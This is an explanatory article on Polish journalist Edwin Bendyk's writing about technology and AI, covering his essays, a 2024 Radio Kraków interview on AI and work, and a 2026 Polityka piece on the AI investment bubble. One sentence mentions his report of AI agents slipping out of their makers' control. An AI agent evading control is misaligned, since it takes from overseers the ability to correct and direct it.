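# Edwin Bendyk's commentary on artificial intelligence in the Polish weekly Polityka

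## Who Edwin Bendyk is and how he wrote about technology before ChatGPT

Edwin Bendyk (born 1965) is a Polish journalist and writer who covers technology, ecology and social change for the weekly *Polityka*. He is also president of the Stefan Batory Foundation, a Warsaw organisation that gives grants to civic groups. His public statements on artificial intelligence (AI) include a radio interview from autumn 2024 and two *Polityka* articles from June and September 2026. By then he had been writing about networks, power and energy for some twenty years. His book *Zatruta studnia* came out in 2002, two decades before the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

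*Polityka* is a centre-left, socially liberal news magazine for the intelligentsia, the educated class that in Poland has long regarded public affairs as its responsibility. It first appeared in 1957 as a tamer replacement for the radical weekly *Po prostu*, and under communism its journalists criticised the system moderately, within the limits the authorities set. In 1990 the staff left the state publisher with the rights to the title and formed a cooperative. The cooperative still runs the magazine and has published books, including two by Bendyk. Circulation fell from 245,000 copies in 2001 to 95,300 in 2021.

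Bendyk headed the magazine's science section until 2020, according to Biennale Warszawa's biographical note *Edwin Bendyk*. Narodowe Centrum Kultury's *Edwin Bendyk*, a note for a June 2025 debate on AI and civil liberties, still lists him in that job, but this is probably an outdated biography, since notices from 2026 call him simply a journalist or columnist.

On 26 June 2020 the foundation's council elected Bendyk, already a board member, to chair the board for a two-year term (Batory Foundation, 2020). He succeeded Aleksander Smolar, who had led the board since 1991 and chose not to stand again, according to Fundacja Batorego's Polish notice. Bendyk was still in the post in mid-2026. Fundacja Batorego's annual report, *Sprawozdanie 2025* (2026), published in June, lists him as president, and Book Arsenal, a literary festival in Kyiv, billed him as chairman for a discussion on 29 May.

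The financier George Soros and leaders of Poland's democratic opposition set up the foundation in 1988. It makes grants and does policy research, some of it close to Bendyk's own subject. In 2025 its staff and the firm Sotrender published eight reports on how candidates used social media in the presidential campaign. The foundation's donors that year included the Open Society Foundations, the European Commission and Google, which gave a year's package of online advertising. Bendyk therefore writes his columns about technology companies and democracy while running an advocacy organisation with a stake in democracy.

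### Networks and power in the early books

*Zatruta studnia* ("The Poisoned Well") is a collection of essays, part reportage, that ends with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bendyk argues that knowledge has become the most important form of capital, that someone will always try to restrict access to it for private ends, and that patents on ideas will slow science and eventually stop it. In a chapter on Frankenstein, he suggests that fear of nature has given way to fear of what progress will bring, and that popular culture turns this fear into new myths of technical apocalypse. He concludes that people can no longer trade freedom for security and are "condemned to freedom".

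In the same book, Bendyk also tells a more hopeful story about networks. During the Zapatista uprising in the Mexican state of Chiapas, poor farmers held off a government partly by winning an audience on the internet. *Antymatrix* (Bendyk, 2004), whose subtitle translates as "man in the labyrinth of the network", continues both themes. Its seventeen chapters, which he calls nodes, include "The dawn of the network society" and "The death of distance", but also "Network empire", "The surveillance state", "In the beginning was the algorithm" and, with a question mark, "The end of man?".

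By 2010 Bendyk was enough of an authority for examiners to set one of his old articles, on whether the internet was a rubbish heap or a treasure house of culture, in that year's national school-leaving exam. *Społeczeństwo sieciowe*, an interview he gave to Mateja (2010) for the journal *Nowe Media*, shows most clearly what he thought networks had changed. His main example was Linux, the free operating system. Until the 1990s, he recalled, people assumed that only a corporation with a hierarchy could build such a complicated product. In 1991 Linus Torvalds wrote a fragment, put it online and asked other programmers to check the idea and carry on with it, and four years later the system worked.

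From this Bendyk concluded that an industrial society looked for the one best way to solve a problem, whereas a network society has several. Software can be written by a corporation, by volunteers, or by a hybrid like Mozilla, whose browser thousands of people built around a paid core of about 250. He would not call this a better society, telling Mateja that it was still capitalist and that little had changed in class conflict since Marx. The later history of Linux supports his reservation. It became the standard system in the data centres of the largest technology companies, so an open way of making software has proved quite compatible with concentrated ownership of the machines that run it.

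In the same interview, Bendyk said that politicians valued the internet much as they valued television and had no idea how it worked. As evidence, he cited the government's recent plan for a register of banned websites, which had set off a protest that ministers did not expect. A much larger protest followed two years later, in January 2012, when thousands of young Poles took to the streets against ACTA, an international treaty on counterfeiting and intellectual property, while hackers knocked government websites offline. On 17 February the government withdrew its support for the treaty.

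In *Bunt sieci* ("The Web Rebellion", 2012), Bendyk called the protests the first great mobilisation of post-communist Poland, a revolt of a networked society against a state that still worked as it had in the twentieth or even the nineteenth century. He thought people were fighting less over the money from music and films than over what power, privacy and ownership would mean once information moved freely. His reading of those weeks is persuasive, and the protesters did win. But stopping a treaty is much easier than governing an infrastructure, and the book came out before anyone could tell whether the movement would last.

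Bendyk also wrote *Miłość, wojna, rewolucja* ("Love, War, Revolution", 2009), subtitled "sketches for a time of crisis", and co-wrote *Jak żyć w świecie, który oszalał* ("How to Live in a World Gone Mad", 2014) with Jacek Santorski and Witold Orłowski.

### The Seneca cliff

His next major book, *W Polsce, czyli wszędzie* ("In Poland, That Is to Say Everywhere", 2020), has a much darker starting point. The title reverses a line from Alfred Jarry's play *Ubu the King*, set "in Poland, that is to say nowhere". According to Sawczuk's review, *Addressing the Complexity* (2020), Bendyk argues that crises in ecology, demography, culture and politics have arrived together, with the Covid-19 pandemic as a symptom, that the existing model of development has outlived its purpose, and that Polish history holds clues to what may happen elsewhere.

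Bendyk (2021) covered the same material in *W Polsce, czyli wszędzie*, a talk to a seminar at the University of Warsaw on 11 March 2021. The talk survives as a set of slides, many of them bare headings, and readers need the book for the reasoning behind several of them.

He began with the Seneca cliff, an idea he credits to the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi. Bardi named it after the Roman philosopher Seneca, who observed that growth is slow and ruin is rapid. On a graph, the curve rises slowly to a peak, then drops far more steeply. This can happen in a fishery. As fish become scarce, owners buy bigger boats and better nets, which keep the catch up and hide the shortage while making it worse. When the catch finally falls, few fish are left to breed and nobody can afford to run the fleet, so the fish stock and the fleet collapse together.

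Bendyk uses the term more loosely. In the book, as Sawczuk quotes it, the cliff is the moment when "the forces of social and physical entropy", meaning the drift towards disorder, overtake people's ability to renew the material and cultural basis of civilisation. This moment is much harder to identify than a bend in a graph of fish catches, because social entropy has no unit of measurement and a society that has passed the edge may look for some years like one that has not. The image works well enough as a warning, but it gives no date or threshold.

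The slides also label the cliff "the crisis of complexity" and list under it the tragedy of the state, the tangled character of social problems and a structural thermodynamic crisis. The book explains the tragedy of the state using the example of Poland under Law and Justice, the nationalist party that came to power in 2015. Bendyk argues that its government responded to a more complicated world by acting as if the world were simple, and so cut the state off from reality.

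### Limits to complexity and the lesson of the chip shortage

In the talk, Bendyk uses "limits to complexity" as a heading without defining it, but he illustrates it with the semiconductor shortage that was stopping carmakers' production lines in early 2021. The lesson of that crisis, he said, was that microprocessors are the strategic resource of the twenty-first century. He described them as the most complex technical objects there are and said the technology was running into physical limits. Three corporations control production, in his account: Intel in the United States, Samsung in South Korea and TSMC in Taiwan. They get their processor-making machines from one firm, ASML of the Netherlands.

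Customers depend on three manufacturers, which all depend on one toolmaker. If one manufacturer fails, customers can in principle switch to the other two, though this may take years. But if the toolmaker fails, all three manufacturers lose their supply of new machines at once, and competition among them does not help.

This was true of the most advanced processors in 2021, but it is too sweeping for chips in general. ASML was the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, but other firms sold equipment for older designs, and many more than three companies manufactured those chips. Carmakers were mostly short of these older, cheaper chips. They had cancelled orders when the pandemic began, and demand then recovered faster than factories could increase production. The shortage is therefore good evidence that a long supply chain can break in a place few people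 were watching, but weaker evidence that relying on three manufacturers and one toolmaker is dangerous. The structure of the industry is enough to support Bendyk's point about concentration.

### Energy return on energy invested

The talk then turned to energy, and to a measure called energy return on energy invested (EROEI). It is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy people spend to obtain it, whether to drill the well, dig the coal, or build and maintain the power station. The share of delivered energy left for the rest of society is 1 − 1/EROEI.

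| EROEI | Spent to produce 100 units | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 95 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

When the return halves from 20 to 10, society loses 5 units out of 100 and may hardly notice. When it halves from 2 to 1, society loses 50 and has nothing left. The loss starts small and then accelerates, as in the Seneca cliff.

Bendyk's historical example is communist Poland, which ran on coal. Without reform, the energy sector became less efficient and needed ever more energy to keep running. At one point, he claims in the book, the country was using as much as 40 per cent of its energy to produce energy and food. If all of that had gone into energy, the return would have been 100 divided by 40, or 2.5. Some went into food, so the true return was higher, but still low enough to explain his alarm. He counts the sector's growing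 inefficiency among the causes of the regime's fall.

Sawczuk describes how the argument then extends to the world. Building wind farms, solar plants and new grids takes a great deal of energy at the start, and most of that energy still has to come from fossil fuels. If governments wait until those fuels are costly to extract, they may no longer be able to pay for the replacement. The logic is sound, but its urgency depends on numbers the talk did not supply, above all the energy return on the new sources. Estimates of that return vary widely depending on which stages of production and delivery the analyst includes. Coal, for example, has a much higher return at the mine than at the socket, because the power station loses more than half of the heat. Poland in the 1980s was also an unusually closed economy with one dominant fuel, so it lacked the options of a country that can import energy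 or switch fuels.

Bendyk also described a similar decline in the growth associated with each dollar of American public debt, from 2.41 dollars in the 1950s to 41 cents in 1970 and 3 cents in 2014. He gave no source on the slide, and this ratio swings with recessions and wars, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of diminishing returns than as a measurement.

### What was in place before November 2022

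In the last part of the talk, Bendyk returned to digital technology. He expected the information revolution and ecological change to converge, with infrastructure growing still more complex and technical and social systems merging into one. He spoke of the arrival of a "programmed world". The state had been an "iron cage of rationality", a phrase that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber and describes a bureaucracy that rules by calculation and procedure. The "algorithmic hyperrationality" of the new system would undermine the state's legitimacy. He listed energy and raw material supplies, management, and a new geopolitics as challenges.

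He did offer one example of a political answer, from France. A technocratic fuel tax had set off the yellow-vest protests there. A national debate followed, then a citizens' panel and finally a climate law. Bendyk evidently thought that a government has to work through complexity with its citizens, as his complaint about Law and Justice also implies.

All three themes, concentration, energy and the fragility of complex systems, were therefore in his work in an earlier form at least twenty months before ChatGPT. In 2021 he worried about concentration in chipmaking, but not yet about the companies that build AI models on those chips, whose power he takes up in 2026. He wrote about energy as the fuel supply of a whole civilisation and did not mention the electricity that data centres use. Fragility was the most developed theme but also the vaguest, because he applied it to a chip factory, a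 coal-fired economy and a government that had lost touch with its country. Sawczuk, who admired the book, found that it sometimes read more like "an intellectual voyage than a disciplined argument", and the slides leave a similar impression.

The term artificial intelligence does not appear in the text of the slides. ChatGPT introduced a mass public to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code after training on large collections of human work. Bendyk described such systems in much the same terms to Radio Kraków in 2024, saying that they learn from the stock of human texts to converse and to create something new. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one question at a time, an AI agent carries out a whole task in many steps, such as finding and repairing a fault in a program. It uses software and the internet and needs little human direction.

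## The 2024 interview on whether AI will make people redundant

Bendyk gave the interview in the second half of October 2024, during a week that the public broadcaster in Kraków devoted to AI. Radio Kraków's series page, *Sztuczna inteligencja. Co nam daje co nam zabiera* ("Artificial intelligence: what it gives us, what it takes away"), lists it with an essay he wrote for the same week. The broadcaster timed the series to the relaunch of its digital channel, which Macao News' *A Polish radio station has come under fire* (2024) dates to Tuesday 22 October. That date is consistent with the interview, in which Bendyk mentions that year's Nobel laureates in economics, announced on 14 October.

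The interviewer, Jacek Bańka, began with Bendyk's written remark that the "march of intellect" that built civilisation might end and people might no longer be needed. Bańka probably meant the essay whose title translates as "Artificial intelligence: more freedom, less personal autonomy". It opens with observers who compare AI to the wheel or fire and call it a revolution. Bendyk finds it a strange revolution, because it has lasted several decades and people have described almost every change in information technology the same way. In the interview, he said it had lasted two hundred years instead.

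### The march of intellect

The slogan dates from the early nineteenth century. Bendyk told Radio Kraków that people could already see then that the modern machine is something like a computer, because it encloses human knowledge in a system. The system assists a person at first, he said, but at some point it begins to dominate. He gave no example, but the Jacquard loom of 1804 fits well. A designer punched the pattern into cards, the cards guided the threads, and a weaver could then produce a cloth whose pattern he did not know. Because the cards now held that knowledge, the weaver lost much of his bargaining power.

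In 1820s Britain, the slogan referred mainly to educating working people through evening institutes and cheap books. The conservatives who mocked it feared that workers would learn too much, nearly the opposite of Bendyk's worry. But the slogan was already linked with machines. A print by Robert Seymour from about 1828 shows the march of intellect as a giant automaton with a head made of books, sweeping away lawyers and quack doctors. The idea that machines store knowledge and then rule the worker is closer to Marx's notebooks of the 1850s.

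Bańka also recalled a line that Bendyk had borrowed from the "chief engineer" of Sun Microsystems, an American computer maker: the future does not need us. This was Bill Joy, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species". He traced his unease to a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. In Kraków the phrase had a narrower meaning, a world in which people survive but nobody has a use for their work.

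### More lives to choose from, fewer decisions of one's own

Bendyk sees a gain and a loss that have come together. When 80 per cent of people had to work the land, he said, their fates were settled in advance. In highly developed countries 2 to 3 per cent now farm, and everyone else has a much wider choice of how to live. The 80 per cent figure fits Poland around 1800 better than England, where agriculture by then employed little more than a third of workers. Poland's share today is still nearer 8 per cent, but neither discrepancy affects his point.

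The loss is of autonomy, meaning a person's ability to make their own decisions, not the number of options they have. Bendyk said that machines take a growing part in particular decisions and that people do not even notice how entangled they are. A courier who works through a delivery app, for example, can start without training and stop when she likes, which gives her one more way of earning a living than her grandmother had. But the software assigns her next order, suggests the route and calculates her pay.

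Bendyk describes this as a single bargain, in which the machine that gave people more choice in how to live also leaves them fewer decisions within the life they choose. The two effects seem easier to separate than he allows. Tractors and combine harvesters freed farmhands from the land without dictating what they did next, and the software that ranks job applicants or assigns deliveries played no part in freeing them. If different technologies are responsible for the gain and the loss, there is more reason for hope than Bendyk concludes, because a society can keep the farm machines and regulate the software.

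### Harari's case for a break with the past

When asked, in effect, whether AI is a break with the past, Bendyk said he had no clear answer and was only showing what was at stake. He noted that every innovation of the past two centuries had people announcing a revolution. These innovations did change the world, he said, yet "for 200 years we are still human".

Two centuries of false alarms are a good but limited reason to doubt that AI will make people redundant. Each earlier machine took over some tasks and left others. Farmhands found work in factories, and later their grandchildren found it in offices, because employers there needed people to do things no machine could. The precedent therefore holds only as long as there is enough such work, and the question about AI is whether there will be.

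Bendyk drew on the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose *Nexus* (2024) had not yet appeared in Polish, for the case that AI is a break with earlier technology. In Bendyk's account, Harari argues that AI differs from every earlier tool because it can shape itself. One system already teaches another, and systems can develop their own ability to act and even to decide. The interview's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that the London company DeepMind presented in 2017.

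AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and random moves, and learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations. Training then adjusted its neural network so that its first guesses came closer to what the search had found and to the actual result of the game. Better guesses improved the next search, and this cycle repeated millions of times. After three days, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero played better without the human games that the older version had started by studying, so the example bears more directly on human redundancy than Bendyk's use of it did.

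It also has limits. Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from each, which isn't possible with court cases or school lessons. People also chose the game, the goal and the method of learning, even though the program changed how it played. Developers have since used related methods in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, and Harari's distinction now applies to much more than board games. By September 2026, Bendyk (2026) was writing in *Sztuczna apokalipsa. Czy AI nas zabije i zmiecie stary porządek* about almost daily reports of AI agents slipping out of their makers' control.

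### Acemoglu, Johnson and the five-dollar day

Bańka then asked whether everyone would join the "superfluous people", a phrase he dated to the early twentieth century. Bendyk replied that this might happen but did not have to. Polish readers may associate the phrase with the sociologist Stefan Czarnowski, who argued in 1935 that people with no place in the economy were easy recruits for political violence.

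For this he relied on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, two of the three economists who had just won the Nobel prize. In *Power and Progress* (2023), as Bendyk summarises it, they examine about a thousand years of technical change and reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. New technology enters social life through institutions, which set the terms of its use. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid had answered Joy along the same lines a generation earlier. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they blamed the "tunnel vision" of technological prophecy, which overlooks so much of the surrounding society that the predicted future seems unavoidable.

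Bendyk's example of an institution is the corporation, which can choose how to use machines. It can use them to get rid of workers, or it can follow Henry Ford, who introduced the assembly line and sharply raised wages because he decided it was better to pay workers well and turn them into buyers of what they made. Bendyk said this solution was not obvious at the time and is no more obvious today.

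A single firm cannot profit by raising wages so that its workers will buy its products, though this is the popular explanation for Ford's 1914 raise. In January of that year, Ford raised the daily wage from about $2.34 to $5 for some 14,000 workers who qualified. Over 300 working days, the extra $2.66 each comes to about $11 million a year. If every one of those workers had bought a new Ford every year at around $500, the company would have taken in $7 million, before subtracting the cost of building the cars.

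Ford had a more pressing reason. Workers found the assembly line so monotonous that they kept leaving, and in 1913 he had to hire about 52,000 people to keep those 14,000 places filled. The higher wage made them stay. So Bendyk is right that the same machine can go with low or high wages, and that managers choose between them. But Ford chose high wages when his line could not run without workers, who were free to quit. He would not have had that reason if the machine could do the work alone.

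Bendyk then moved from Ford to AI. People can use it to replace workers, or they can create conditions in which a person works with the machine and gets more done. He said that if they find the rules for such cooperation, the question of redundancy will stop making sense, because cooperation will be the obvious strategy. People can still influence the technology's direction.

### What AI can do for science and the past

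In the more cheerful last part of the conversation, Bańka wondered whether AI might help recover the past. Bendyk pointed to the digital humanities, in which scholars use computers to analyse large collections of texts. They can trace who wrote to whom and so reconstruct how ideas travelled during the Enlightenment, whose thinkers had built a kind of internet out of letters. He credited Denis Diderot with about 20,000 letters. That figure is usually given for Voltaire, whose standard edition contains more than 20,000 letters to and from him. Diderot's surviving letters number in the hundreds.

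Bendyk said that scientific knowledge has doubled every 12 to 15 years since the seventeenth century, so nobody can now master even a part of it as Newton could. The slower rate is believable, as it would have multiplied the stock of knowledge about 16 million times since the first journals appeared in 1665. The faster rate would have multiplied it about a billion times, which is far too much. Either way no one can read it all, and Bendyk expects AI to find connections that specialists have missed. His example, the Covid-19 vaccines, is not the best one. AI helped at several points, but the vaccines were developed quickly mostly because of years of earlier research on coronaviruses and messenger RNA, public money, and running stages of the trials in parallel.

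His claims about failure were better supported. Citing *The Science of Science*, which the network researcher Albert-László Barabási co-wrote, he said that new tools let researchers study why projects fail, and that explaining a failure may show how to solve the problem. Laboratories would first have to record their failures, which journals rarely publish.

### Cooperation and replacement in practice

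That same week, Radio Kraków was running its own test of Bendyk's hope. It had handed its channel OFF Radio Kraków to three fictional presenters in their early twenties, Emi, Kuba and Alex, each on air for two hours every weekday. Journalists invented the characters, drafted the scripts with AI tools, checked them and used software to turn them into speech. The editor-in-chief, Marcin Pulit, stressed that the tools worked only because living journalists used them, and told Radio Kraków that the sensitivity on air would come from real people.

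Mateusz Demski, one of the journalists the station had let go, published an open letter against replacing people with AI presenters, and 15,000 people signed a petition in his support within a day, according to ZME Science. The station had planned to use the presenters for up to three months but dropped them after about a week.

Pulit and Demski were describing the same arrangement, in which the people who prepared the scripts cooperated with a machine and the former presenters lost their place on air. Bendyk treats cooperation and replacement as alternatives between which a society chooses, but a firm can do both at once by having fewer people work with the machine. The protest supports his other claim, that people can push back, though it helped that the employer was a public broadcaster with a reputation to lose.

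The wider evidence on employment was mixed at first. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, matched surveys of Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records and found practically no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll data and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. The fall was concentrated where AI mostly automates work, and the study found no such decline where AI mostly assists workers, which is good evidence for Bendyk's distinction.

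Job losses have since appeared across the call center industry. In "After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking", Revelio Labs (October 2026) put employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The fall is modest, and its timing alone cannot prove that chatbots caused it.

AI's capabilities have changed much faster than employment figures, which lag behind them. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as design, animation and data analysis, at least as well as a human professional. In "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues reported 2.5 per cent for the best agent. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

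A client's incentives change with that score. The original projects cost about 630 dollars on average. Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a freelancer only if the agent fails. The expected saving is the success rate times the freelancer's fee:

| Success rate | Expected saving on a 630-dollar project |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 16 dollars |
| 41.3% | 260 dollars |

The attempt is worthwhile if running the agent and checking its work cost less than the saving. In 2025 the saving was 16 dollars, which would hardly have covered a client's time to open and judge the files. A saving of 260 dollars leaves room for a careful review. These are rough estimates, because they assume that the client can recognise good work and that success does not depend on a project's price. The index also measures only agents working alone, so it does not show how much a freelancer might achieve with one. Even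 so, when Bendyk spoke, cooperation was the only way to use AI for most such work. For about two projects in five, it is now one option among others, and often the more expensive one.

### Whether institutions can still steer

Cooperation may also turn out to be temporary. For some years around 2005, a chess player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Then the programs improved until the human partner added almost nothing. If work in general goes the same way, employers will have no commercial reason to keep the human, and it is hard to see what rules of cooperation would mean.

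Acemoglu and Johnson's book allows a fuller reply than Bendyk had time to give. They distinguish average productivity, the output per worker, from marginal productivity, the output that one more worker adds. Suppose 100 people in a warehouse ship 1,000 parcels a day. The owner installs robots, and 10 people now ship the same number. Output per worker has risen tenfold, but an eleventh person would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or raise wages. Technology raises pay when it makes additional workers more useful, for instance by creating new tasks, and when workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

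Both conditions are partly political. Governments that tax wages more heavily than equipment make it artificially cheap to replace workers, and Acemoglu and Johnson would tax the two equally. They would also subsidise technology that complements workers and give labour a stronger voice in how firms use it. On this view, how far AI replaces people depends partly on what companies have decided to build, and developers who compete to automate whole projects will get better at doing so.

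This is a sound reply to determinism, but it weakens as AI replaces more workers. Ford's workers could force a choice on him by leaving. A freelancer whose client prefers an AI agent can't make that threat, and a subsidy for cooperation has to outweigh the saving from using the agent, which grows with each new model. Institutions could still decide who receives the income from machines, so company ownership of AI, which Bendyk takes up in 2026, would matter more than how work is organised. Institutions would have to act through votes, taxes and law, because employers' need for labour would give workers little leverage.

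Bendyk's claim that this "may happen, but does not have to" is therefore still defensible, though harder to defend than in 2024. Workers have the most influence over the rules while employers still need their labour, and legislation is slow. The European Union took about three years to turn its proposal for an AI Act into law, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months.

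## The June 2026 article on the AI investment bubble, company power and regulation

Bendyk turned from work to money in *Jak poskromić AI?* ("How to tame AI?"), the *Polityka* cover story of 16 June 2026 (Bendyk, 2026). The article begins with the stock market debut of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX four days earlier. According to the summary above the text, AI is living on credit and inflating a great investment bubble, meaning a rise in asset prices beyond what later earnings can justify. The summary leaves readers to judge which of two outcomes is better. Either the bubble bursts and causes a global economic crisis, or AI develops and brings a new political system that already has a name, technofascism.

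Magazine editors often write such summaries, so Bendyk may not be solely responsible for how sharply this one puts the choice. *Polityka* keeps most of the article for subscribers, and the free opening includes his figures but no answer to the question.

### Why a rocket company is an AI story

Bendyk describes SpaceX as a conglomerate that flies spacecraft, runs the Starlink satellite network and supplies infrastructure for AI. Most of the AI business is a recent addition. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.3 trillion, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026). The AI division took about 60 per cent of the group's capital spending in 2025 but lost billions of dollars, and its revenue grew by only about 22 per cent, according to *The SpaceX IPO filing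 is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that SpaceX nevertheless presented itself to investors as an AI company.

SpaceX's debut raised $75 billion, more than twice the previous record, and the shares closed 19 per cent up. Bendyk puts the company's value that day at $2.1 trillion and notes that it makes no profit. Both statements fit The Straits Times' *SpaceX value surges past $2 trillion in historic IPO debut* (2026), which gives a 2025 loss of nearly $5 billion on revenue of $18.7 billion. Buyers paid roughly $110 for every dollar of annual revenue. Morningstar analysts valued the company at about $780 billion, a little over a third of the market price.

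He also writes that the debut made four thousand employees millionaires. The figure probably comes from an estimate by Hiive, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Space Daily's *In a single afternoon on the Nasdaq* (2026) gives Hiive's estimate as more than 4,400 current and former employees, whose wealth was on paper.

### Where the big numbers come from

Bendyk attributes the enthusiasm to a promise about the future, citing a projection by Morgan Stanley, one of the banks that handled the share sale, that SpaceX could "earn" $3.4 trillion in 2040. The Polish verb can suggest profit, but he correctly calls the sum revenue in the next sentence. Reuters' *Morgan Stanley expects SpaceX revenue to hit $3.4 trillion in 2040*, dated 5 June, passed on a *Wall Street Journal* report that relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

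Revenue has to grow by about 41 per cent a year to get from $18.7 billion to $3.4 trillion in fifteen years. PitchBook, which focused on the original business without xAI, forecast $150 billion for 2040, less than a twentieth as much. Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from businesses that barely exist yet. In July, Morgan Stanley's own analysts published a figure of $3.3 trillion and similarly cautioned that it depended on several unproven technologies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX's $3.3 Trillion Revenue Forecast Depends on Creating New Markets* (2026).

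Bendyk's next figure, a market of $28.5 trillion, comes from the prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells them shares. Fortune (2026) listed its parts:

| Market claimed in the prospectus | Trillion dollars |
|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | 22.7 |
| AI infrastructure | 2.4 |
| Satellite internet and mobile service | 1.6 |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | 0.76 |
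| Digital advertising | 0.6 |
| Space | 0.37 |

The first line makes up about four fifths of the total, and SpaceX has strong competitors in that business. The total is the most SpaceX could take if it won every possible customer outside China and Russia, not a forecast, and it nearly equals US gross domestic product, as Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) explains. Bendyk mentions the two excluded countries but not the assumption that SpaceX wins every customer, so his readers may think the figure is more certain than it is.

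He then cites a mid-2023 estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey, which put the annual effects of AI and automation at up to $25.6 trillion. *AI's Economic Potential Could Reach $25.6 Trillion, McKinsey Predicts* (O'Sullivan, 2023) reports this as the top of a range starting at $17.1 trillion, with generative AI accounting for at most $4.4 trillion. Bendyk adds that generative AI is only part of a larger and older market, and that McKinsey's estimate includes higher productivity as well as sales of AI services.

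It follows from this last point, though Bendyk does not say so, that buyers cannot sensibly pay $26.5 trillion a year for AI if it is worth at most $25.6 trillion a year to everyone. McKinsey estimated the benefit to the whole economy, most of which would go to the companies that use AI and to their customers, while SpaceX's $26.5 trillion is what sellers might charge. AI agents can now do much more than McKinsey's analysts had seen in 2023, so the true benefit may be larger. But buyers will still want to keep a good part of it, and competition between sellers usually lets them.

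### How borrowing can turn spending into a bubble

A data centre costs a great deal before it earns anything, and newer chips soon make its own uncompetitive. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 8 per cent to build one and has to repay the loan over five years, before that happens. It owes about $2.5 billion a year. If it earns the $3.5 billion in revenue it expects and pays $0.7 billion for electricity and staff, it has $2.8 billion left and can meet the payment. If customers spend a fifth less than expected, it has only $2.1 billion left and defaults, even though the data centre works and most of the expected revenue has come in.

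Share prices and spending can also push each other up. When investors expect high revenue, AI companies can sell shares at high prices and borrow cheaply, so they order more chips. The chip makers then report record sales, which investors read as proof of demand, and some chip makers invest part of the money in the AI companies that buy from them. This can continue for years if final customers eventually pay enough. If they don't, lenders charge more interest, AI companies order fewer chips, and the chip makers lose the sales that investors took as proof of demand.

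Timing is a particular problem for borrowers. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* gave a range of 2030 to 2060 for the automation of half of today's work activities. A borrower who relied on such a forecast and had a loan due in 2031 could be ruined even if the forecast proved right, because the automation might come decades later.

"Living on credit" therefore describes data centres built with loans better than the event Bendyk opens with, SpaceX's $75 billion share sale. A company never has to repay its shareholders. If the price collapses, they lose their money, but no lender fails as a direct result. The difference matters for his prediction of a global crisis. The fall in technology shares after 2000 wiped out trillions of dollars in share value and brought a mild recession in the United States. The fall in American house prices after 2006 brought down banks around the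 world, because banks had financed the houses with debt and had borrowed heavily themselves. Which of these an AI bust would resemble more depends on how much of the building is financed with loans and who made them. Bendyk's opening figures cover only revenue and share prices.

Losses on shares could still spread widely. Private investors received about a fifth of the SpaceX offering, an unusually large portion. The Straits Times expected the company to enter the Nasdaq 100 index within about a month under new fast-entry rules. Funds that track the index would then have to buy the shares at whatever the market price is, so many people who save through them would own part of SpaceX without choosing to.

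### What the share falls of autumn 2026 can show

Five months after the article, AI shares fell sharply. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 per cent and closed at 24,315, about 12 per cent below its October record ("AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...", The Next Web, November 2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which might slow data-centre construction ("Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year", November 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November ("Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...", 24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

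The first two worries are the ones in Bendyk's summary. But a fall of this size is weak evidence of a bubble. In theory, a share is worth all the income it will bring, discounted because future income is worth less than income today. If that income starts at D a year and grows at a steady rate g, and investors want a return of r, the share is worth D / (r − g). With r at 8 per cent and g at 5 per cent, that is 33 times its first year's income. If investors lower their estimate of growth to 4.5 per cent, it is worth 28.6 times, a drop of 14 per cent. A cut of half a percentage point in expected long-term growth can therefore produce a slightly larger fall than the Nasdaq's, and both the old and new prices could have been reasonable.

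The same arithmetic means that high prices do not prove anyone right either. Whether there is a bubble depends on later earnings, which come in over years. The decline so far is also small compared with earlier ones. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. On 4 December 2026 it closed at 24,187 (Xinhua, "U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...", December 2026), within 1 per cent of its level a month earlier.

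Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. So the money has bought real equipment, and growth was still very fast in mid-2026 despite the slowdown. The data end there, so they cannot show whether the autumn falls reduced orders.

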